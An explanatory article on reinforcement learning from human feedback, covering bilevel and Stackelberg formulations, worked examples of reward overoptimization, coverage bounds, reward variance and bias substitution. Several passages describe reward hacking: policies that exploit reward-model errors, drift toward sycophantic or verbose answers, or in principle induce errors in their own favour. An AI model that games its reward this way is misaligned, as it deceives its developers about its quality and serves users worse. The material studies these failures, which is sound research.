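# Bilevel formulations of learning from human preferences: reward models that account for the policy trained on them

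## What does the standard pipeline do, and what makes a problem bilevel?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, after the initial training on text, to make answers more helpful and less harmful. People compare pairs of outputs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The system being trained, called the policy, is a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. It then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for human judges, who could not read every response that training generates.

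Developers usually fit the reward model once and then train the policy against it, so the reward model learns from the outputs of one system and scores the outputs of another. A bilevel formulation treats the two fits as a single problem, in which one fit accounts for how the other will respond to it. Papers that formulate RLHF this way date from 2023, but the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a game with this structure between firms in 1934.

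### The sequential pipeline

The pipeline starts from a language model that can already predict text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers to get the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes two limits of training on examples alone. Good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or safety rarely come down to one correct answer. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In the survey's running example, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that its information may be out of date. The annotator prefers the second answer, and the data record that choice but not how much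 better the answer was.

To collect such data, developers draw two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and an annotator marks the winner, $y_w$, and the loser, $y_l$. Turning these verdicts into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden value $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their values:

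$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

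The reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, estimates the hidden values. It usually begins as a copy of a language model, with a part that outputs a single number in place of the final layer. Developers choose $\phi$ to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi;\mathcal{D})=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

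where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. The loss is small when winners score well above losers. Because only differences enter, adding the same amount $f(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons settle how far apart two responses lie but supply no zero point. The average also runs only over pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. A kind of response that never occurs there contributes nothing to the loss, and whatever score the network gives it is extrapolation.

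In the last stage developers freeze the reward model and train a policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, to maximize

$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_\phi(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference policy, which the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures:

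$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one rarely gave. The positive number $\beta$ sets its weight. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the penalty keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Because text consists of discrete words, developers cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to $\theta$, so they have typically used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

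### The optimal policy in closed form

If the policy can represent any probability distribution at all, the last stage has an exact solution. The derivation takes a few lines and bears on nearly every bilevel method for RLHF. Fix a prompt $x$ and write the reward simply as $r$. Inserting the definition of the KL divergence puts both terms under one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

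Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization without moving the optimum. Since $r/\beta=\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward then fits inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{m(x,y)}\right],\qquad m(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not generally add up to one. Dividing by their sum repairs that. Let

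$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}m(x,y),\qquad q(y\mid x)=\frac{m(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)-\log Z(x)$. The choice of $\pi$ does not affect $Z(x)$. By Gibbs' inequality a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The optimum is therefore $\pi=q$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{m(x,y)}{Z(x)}=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

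The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies the probability of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes, so it doesn't matter at this stage that the reward model has no fixed zero point. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. PPO only approximates the best policy, using a network that may not be able to represent it exactly.

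The exponential makes the policy very sensitive to errors about rare responses. Take an invented prompt with three possible responses, which people value at 0 (A), 1 (B) and −1 (C). The reference policy gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.29 and C with 0.01. Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 3. Such an error comes easily: of a hundred pairs drawn from the reference policy only about two include C, and a couple of careless labels could mislead the fit. The closed form then gives these optimal policies:

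| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward-model score | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | −0.28 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.98 | −0.98 |

The proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, rises each time the penalty is loosened. The true utility, which is what people actually value, rises slightly at first as probability moves from A to B, then collapses as C takes over. Reward overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising during training while true utility stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same pattern in practice, where performance by human standards improves at first and then often begins to decline.

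The example also contains a distribution mismatch, because the reward model learned from outputs unlike those the trained policy produces. Response C appeared in 2% of the comparisons but makes up 99% of the final policy's output. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, attribute such mismatches to optimization, which moves the policy away from the distribution that supplied the data. Mismatch commonly causes overoptimization, but so can a reward model too simple to capture human preferences, because it can be wrong even about outputs like those it was trained on.

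### Iterated RLHF

An obvious remedy is to go back to the annotators. Anthropic's researchers proposed doing so repeatedly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores and put this down to a lack of data there. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the reason for the gap: the first comparisons come from the initial model, whose outputs mostly earn low rewards. Iterated RLHF fills it with a loop:

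1. Draw pairs of responses from the current policy, which in the first round is the reference policy.
2. Ask people which response in each pair they prefer.
3. Fit a new reward model, usually on the new comparisons together with the old ones.
4. Train a policy against the new reward model, then return to the first step.

Wolf and colleagues divide the choices in this loop into those about data and those about models. Developers can keep only the latest comparisons, pool all of them, or sample from every round to keep the amount of computation steady. They can use the newest reward model alone or average it with earlier ones, and they can start each policy from the reference policy, the previous round's policy, or a blend. Anthropic mixed old and new comparisons and trained fresh models in every round. It also collected data from several versions of the policy at once, because reinforcement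 learning narrows the range of a policy's outputs, so data from a single version would have been less varied. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the two responses in a pair may come from different policies, so that the comparisons cover more of the responses a model could give. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that modern post-training involves many rounds of feedback and optimization.

In iterative RLHF, each policy helps determine the reward model that will score the next policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) calls this a feedback loop, and game theory enters the subject because of it.

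### Leader, follower and best response

A bilevel problem is an optimization problem with a second one inside it. In the general form that Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, use, with the letters changed to avoid a clash with prompts and responses, it reads

$$\min_{u,\,v}\; f(u,v)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad v\in\arg\min_{v'}\; g(u,v')$$

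A leader chooses $u$ to minimize $f(u,v)$. A follower observes $u$ and picks the $v$ that is best by its own objective $g$, called its best response $v^*(u)$. The leader cannot set $v$ directly but knows how the follower will respond to each $u$, so it in effect minimizes $f(u,v^*(u))$. When every $u$ has a single best response, this is a function of $u$ alone, though often hard to compute. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game and its solution a Stackelberg equilibrium.

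As a small example, a ferry company spends 2 to provide each crossing, and its licence caps the fare at 9. At a fare of $p$, passengers make $q=10-p$ thousand crossings, the quantity that maximizes their benefit $10q-q^2/2$ minus what they pay. At the present fare of 4, the company sells 6 thousand crossings and earns a profit of $(4-2)\times 6=12$ thousand.

A manager who treats the 6 thousand crossings as fixed will raise the fare to the cap and expect a profit of $7\times 6=42$. But only 1 thousand crossings remain at that fare, so the profit is 7. Measuring demand again does not help, because a manager who treats the new figure as fixed will still choose the highest permitted fare. A manager who anticipates how demand responds to the fare maximizes $(p-2)(10-p)$ instead, sets the fare at 6, sells 4 thousand crossings and earns 16.

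The calculus shows where the two managers part. The true effect of a small rise in the fare is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,(p-2)\,q(p)=q(p)+(p-2)\,\frac{dq}{dp}=(10-p)-(p-2)$$

The first manager keeps only the first term, $q(p)$, which is positive at every permitted fare. The second term is the loss from passengers who stay away, and it arises through the follower's response. Bilevel methods for RLHF differ largely in how they calculate the corresponding term or avoid calculating it.

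The first manager settles at a fare of 9 with 1 thousand crossings. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Stackelberg solution for games in which the players act in sequence. In the ferry example, the order of moves is worth 9 thousand to the company. The difference may be smaller in other problems, and if the follower hardly reacts, the leader gains little by anticipating the reaction.

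### Two problems in turn

The sequential pipeline has two optimizers, as a bilevel problem does, but it runs them one after the other. With $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}$ for the comparisons of the reference policy's outputs, it computes

$$\hat\phi=\arg\min_{\phi}\,\mathcal{L}(\phi;\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}),\qquad\text{then}\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\,J(\theta,\hat\phi)$$

The reward model's parameters enter the policy's objective, but the policy's parameters $\theta$ do not appear in the reward model's loss. That loss therefore doesn't distinguish between two reward models that predict the recorded comparisons equally well, even if one leads to a useful policy and the other to a policy that always answers C. Telling them apart would require outputs from the trained policy, which don't exist yet when the reward model is trained.

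In iterated RLHF, the policy enters the reward model's loss only as a source of data. Round $k$ fits the reward model to comparisons of outputs from $\pi_{k-1}$, then trains $\pi_k$ to maximize that reward model's score. Each update treats the other model as fixed and has no term for how it will change in response, much like the ferry manager who measures demand again after every fare change. The analogy doesn't establish how much this omission matters, because fresh comparisons correct errors, and once the reward model is accurate on the relevant outputs, there is little left to anticipate.

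### Two orders of play

A bilevel version of RLHF has to say who moves first. Let $\mathcal{L}(\phi;\pi)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss over pairs that come from policy $\pi$, with labels from people. If the reward model leads, the problem is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\phi;\pi^*_\phi\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi^*_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi,\phi)$$

The reward model must now predict human choices between outputs of the policy trained on it. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) puts the choice of reward first and the policy's training second, as do Shen and colleagues. This order suits a designer who selects a reward knowing that training will then optimize the policy hard against it.

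If the policy leads, the roles change places:

$$\max_{\theta}\;J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\phi}\,\mathcal{L}(\phi;\pi_\theta)$$

Here the policy is set first, people compare its outputs, and the reward model is then fitted to their judgments. Gauthier and colleagues use this order, following work by Makar-Limanov and colleagues, and consider it the natural one when developers train the reward model close to convergence between policy updates.

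The two problems differ in whether the follower has a unique best response. When the reward model leads, the closed form above gives the policy's best response, which is unique for any $\beta$ above zero as long as the policy can represent every distribution. When the policy leads, the Bradley-Terry loss alone does not determine a unique reward model, because the free amount $f(x)$ lets many reward models fit equally well while giving the policy different scores. Gauthier and colleagues add a regularization term to the reward model's loss and assume that the sum has exactly one minimum.

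The leader's objective also depends on which model leads. When the reward model leads, the objective is to predict accurately on the outputs that will occur. When the policy leads, the objective is to score highly under a reward model trained partly on the policy's own outputs. This favours policies that avoid errors that retraining will expose and, at least in principle, policies that encourage reward-model errors in their favour. Neither objective includes true utility, which enters only through the labels that people supply.

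## Why can a reward model that fits its data still mislead a policy?

One wrong score for a rare response can ruin a trained policy, as the earlier example with responses A, B and C showed. If we make the error in that example larger, we can calculate how little it would show in the reward model's fit.

### One wrong score

There are again three possible responses to one prompt, with new probabilities and true utilities. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C, which is worthless, an 8. With $\beta=1$, the closed form gives the policy in the last column:

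| Response | Reference policy | True utility | Reward-model score | Reference probability × $e^{\text{score}}$ | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1.63 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.39 | 2 | 2 | 2.88 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 8 | 29.81 | 0.87 |

The trained policy picks C about 87% of the time. Its average score rises from 1.46 to 7.16, while true utility falls from 1.38 to about 0.22. Training on the true utilities with the same penalty would have raised true utility to about 1.63.

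A test on held-out comparisons would barely reveal the error. Only 2% of random pairs from the reference policy contain C, and the reward model correctly ranks 96% of the pairs whose two responses differ. On such pairs from the trained policy, it ranks only 3% correctly, because nearly all of them compare C with A or B. Fresh comparisons from the trained policy would therefore expose the error.

A reward model can give C a score of 8 even when it is fitted correctly. Suppose people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, preferring C to A 27% of the time and C to B 12% of the time, and the data contain 100 random pairs for this prompt. In about 7% of such datasets, C is compared with another response at least once and is preferred every time. The likelihood then has no maximum, because each increase in C's score makes the recorded preferences more probable. The score keeps rising until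 regularization or the end of training stops it. For those datasets, a score of 8 fits better than the correct score of 0. A thousand comparisons on the same prompt would make this extremely rare, but developers usually spread their labels over many prompts, each with countless possible responses.

In a similar example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the reward correlates positively with true acceptability on the original generator's outputs, but optimizing for it still shifts probability to a "hack" that the generator produced 2% of the time.

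The closed form describes training that runs to completion, but real training may stop well before then. If each response has its own adjustable log-probability, the first step of gradient training changes it in proportion to the response's probability times the gap between its score and the average. For B that product is $0.39\times(2-1.46)=0.21$, and for C it is $0.01\times(8-1.46)=0.07$. B gains faster at first, although C scores four times as high. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a general version of this result for a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. If the proxy and the true reward differ only on outputs that start out improbable enough, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. The permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training. So a short run may well end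 before C takes over.

### Low error and high regret

A policy's regret is the difference between the best possible policy's true utility and its own. In the example, the reward model's average absolute error on the reference policy's outputs is $0.01\times 8=0.08$, or 4% of the range of true utilities. The best policy always answers B and has a true utility of 2, so the trained policy's regret is 1.78, or 89% of the range.

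Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low expected error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret if the data give every possible action in every situation some positive probability. However, they also prove that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for deviating from the reference policy.

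Suppose there is one prompt and finitely many responses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error on the data and $p_{\min}$ the probability of the rarest response in the data. No single score can be wrong by more than $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$, since a larger error would push the average above $\varepsilon$. A policy that maximizes the learned score therefore has regret of at most $2\varepsilon/p_{\min}$, with up to $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$ from overrating the response it chooses and up to $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$ from underrating the best one. This bound is weak when $p_{\min}$ is small. To guarantee regret below 0.1 in the example, the average error would have to be below 0.0005.

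For the negative result, suppose a bad response has probability $p$ in the data and its score is raised by $h$. The average error grows by only $ph$. Without a KL penalty, the policy moves to the bad response as soon as $h$ exceeds the response's true disadvantage. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the extra score must also make up for the response's rarity, which takes roughly another $\beta\log(1/p)$. This adds $p\,\beta\log(1/p)$ to the average error, which still goes to zero as $p$ does. For $\beta=1$ and a one-in-a-million response, the added error is about 0.000014.

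These worst-case results show how much damage a reward model with a given error could do to a policy. Many reward models with that error will do far less damage, but a developer who knows only the average error can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

### Coverage

A bound from 2026 makes the dependence on the data explicit. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare the objective that developers measure during training with the same objective under the true reward. Part of the difference is reward shift, the reward model's average error on the trained policy's own outputs. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and responses behind the preference data, and $D_\theta$ the distribution that the trained policy produces. An average under $D_\theta$ equals an average under $D_{\text{train}}$ with each case weighted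 by $D_\theta/D_{\text{train}}$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}\big[r_\phi-r^*\big]\Big|\;\le\;\underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\Big[\big(D_\theta/D_{\text{train}}\big)^2\Big]}}_{C(\theta)}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(r_\phi-r^*)^2\big]}}_{\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}}$$

The coverage coefficient $C(\theta)$ equals 1 when the policy's outputs match the training data and grows as the policy favours outputs that were rare there. In the three-response example, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.01\times 64}=0.8$. The coverage coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and 8.69 for the trained one, so the bound rises from 0.8 to 6.95. The actual gap between average score and average utility after training is also 6.95. The bound is this tight only because the entire error is on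 the response that the policy moved to. A policy could also move to rare outputs that the reward model scores correctly, in which case $C(\theta)$ would be large even though the reward model had not misled the policy.

For a fixed policy tested on $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each, the full theorem reads as follows, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\big|\hat J-J^*\big|\;\le\;C(\theta)\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}\;+\;\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\Big)\,(1+2\beta\tau)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}\;+\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}\big[|\ell-\ell^{\tau}|\big]$$

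The first term, the reward shift, falls only if the reward model fits better on its training distribution or if the comparisons come from outputs closer to the policy's own. Sampling more prompts and responses does not reduce it, but does reduce the second term, which is sampling error. The last term arises because implementations often clip the log-ratio $\ell=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which keeps training stable but changes the objective.

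Tang and colleagues assume that $C(\theta)$ is finite, which fails if the policy produces something that the data could never have contained. Their $L_{\text{train}}$ also measures error against the true reward, which pairwise labels do not reveal. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining failures than for certifying a particular reward model. One practical refinement splits the coverage coefficient into a factor for prompts and a factor for responses, because new kinds of questions from users require different data than new kinds of answers from the policy.

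### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, which gradient training depends on. Suppose another reward model in the three-response example gives A 1.8, B 2 and C 0. It ranks every pair correctly, and its scores span the same range as the true utilities. But most of that range separates C from the other two, so the first push towards B is less than a quarter as strong as under the true utilities. Even at the end of training with $\beta=1$, the policy's expected true utility is 1.44 instead of 1.63.

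Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this formally in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reward variance is the variance of the scores across a given policy's outputs for a prompt. When it is low, the training objective is nearly flat around the starting policy. The time needed to raise the average reward, whether proxy or true, by a fixed amount grows at least like the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time about ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while a model that ranks almost every pair incorrectly can raise true reward quickly, provided it scores a good response well above everything else.

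The best reward model depends on the policy, because reward variance depends on the outputs the policy actually produces. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes produces the first response but rarely the second learns quickly from the model that rewards the first. It learns almost nothing from the other model, which gives the same score to nearly everything the policy produces. If a policy instead sometimes produces the second response but rarely the first, the other reward model is better.

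In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia-2.8B. They built reward models from different mixtures of comparisons, some between the initial policy's own outputs and some between outputs in a public dataset, UltraFeedback. They put all scores on a common scale before measuring variance:

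| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of them | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None of them | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), training on one proxy raised true reward more than training on the ground truth did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues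 note that accuracy can correlate positively in other collections of reward models. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, since true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the ground truth and could then fall. When the researchers tested four public reward models on several language models, the one that raised true reward most varied with the language model.

Shang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, add that some reward model errors help training. When the policy already produces a mediocre output often, training can make that output even more likely and stall for a long time. A reward model that scores the output too low helps the policy avoid this. They therefore weighted each ranking mistake by how much it was likely to harm training. This weighted measure usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did,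 although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimization continues. Human labels would have cost too much to measure this throughout optimization, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

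They measured distance from the initial policy as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. With $a$ and $b$ for the fitted constants, which differ between the two methods, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$, and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain returns to zero at $e\approx 2.7$ times that distance. Both formulas are empirical, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then found that it still held up to $n=60{,}000$.

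Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of the smaller policy. Gao and colleagues also calculated that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. The observed decline must therefore come from some other kind of error, such as one that is largest where scores are highest, as with response C.

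Their curves did not yield a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Their model treats the true values of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within KL divergence $K$ of a reference policy that is independent of those values can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average. The data set a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the others. The best of $2M$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above the mean, and no policy can beat that on average, however well the proxy is fitted. Because the smaller limit applies, a KL budget much above $\log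 M$ risks overoptimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%.

The test of the law used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the responses' values, so it does not directly cover comparisons of outputs from a policy already improved using earlier comparisons.

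*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) connects overoptimization with accuracy. Its reward models are language models that compare two stories and pick the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The policy was trained on these choices between new pairs of its own stories, while the reward model stayed fixed. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results on an Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a single number.

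Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set, at every size, than judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Training raised the accuracy of a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with that judge peaked at a rating of 803 from the gold model, then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy trained with the untrained version of the judge had a rating of 542. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model is itself a learned judge, and a limited check with another one was inconclusive overall.

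### What a KL penalty prevents

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a policy with a finite KL penalty must give zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference policy. This fully protects the policy from reward errors on those responses, but language models rarely assign any text a probability of exactly zero. In practice, the protection therefore depends on how large the penalty is for moving to a rare response. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability $p$ has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the reference policy. This is 4.6 for response C and only 13.8 for a one-in-a-million response. A large enough error in the reward model's score can outweigh the resulting penalty.

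The penalty also restrains both good and bad changes. In the three-response example, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 improves true utility after training from 0.22 to 1.20. At $\beta=4$ it is 1.38, the same as before training, and the best setting, near $\beta=7$, gives 1.39. A penalty strong enough to keep C rare also stops nearly all of the useful movement from A to B, because it depends only on the probabilities, not on which scores are reliable. Pessimistic methods try to account for reliability by lowering scores where the data are thin.

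Gao and colleagues found much the same in their reinforcement learning runs. A KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not improve it at any given distance from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Stopping can still help a great deal. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares KL-penalized training with a variant that rewards randomness in the policy's outputs and has no reference policy. The KL-penalized runs stayed stable. Without a reference, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model drifted into severe overoptimization, even with very tight limits on the size of each update. Together, the two studies suggest that a KL penalty guards well against runaway drift but does little to correct a reward model that favors the wrong outputs.

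### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

Reward-model errors are often systematic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that learn to give long, deferential, neatly formatted answers because such answers tend to score highly. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a trait that is overrepresented among the reference policy's high-scoring outputs generally becomes more common as optimization strengthens, although rare outputs with extreme scores can reverse the trend. An obvious fix is to identify the trait and subtract its contribution from the reward.

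Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how correcting a reward with a length penalty can replace one problem with another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, or piece of a word, in the response. Under the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a multiple-choice test alone would have missed the damage. Runs without the length penalty showed neither the overconfidence nor the loss of accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused both.

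The closed form for the best policy explains the mechanism. Subtracting $g\,\phi_1(x,y)$ from the reward, where $\phi_1$ is length and $g$ the size of the correction, multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(-g\,\phi_1/\beta)$ before rescaling. For a small correction, the average of any other trait $\phi_2$ on a given prompt then changes by about

$$-\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(\phi_1,\phi_2)$$

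where the covariance is over the outputs of the policy $\pi$ that was optimal before the correction. Hedging takes words, so shorter answers tend to sound more confident. The covariance of length and confidence is then negative, and a penalty on length raises confidence.

Developers usually use a fixed collection of responses to estimate a bias and check that they have removed it, but these covariances may differ there. Lamparth and colleagues prove that evaluators cannot determine from any score on such a collection whether a repair worked, even if they know the true reward of every response in it. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data fixed, so the scores stay the same, and varies only the reference policy. Across four reference policies, the same repair works without side effects, works but shifts another bias, replaces one bias with another, or overcorrects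 and lowers true reward.

Published corrections show signs of the same gap. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled responses to different prompts, one calibration method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, which compete during training, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the new correlation was stronger than the original. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported enough to rule out the substitution of one bias for another.

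Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on the outputs it selects, using a short training run or best-of-$n$ sampling, with at least two reference policies. Evaluators should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. The test can detect substitution only among the traits they measure.

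## What changes when the reward model must anticipate the policy?

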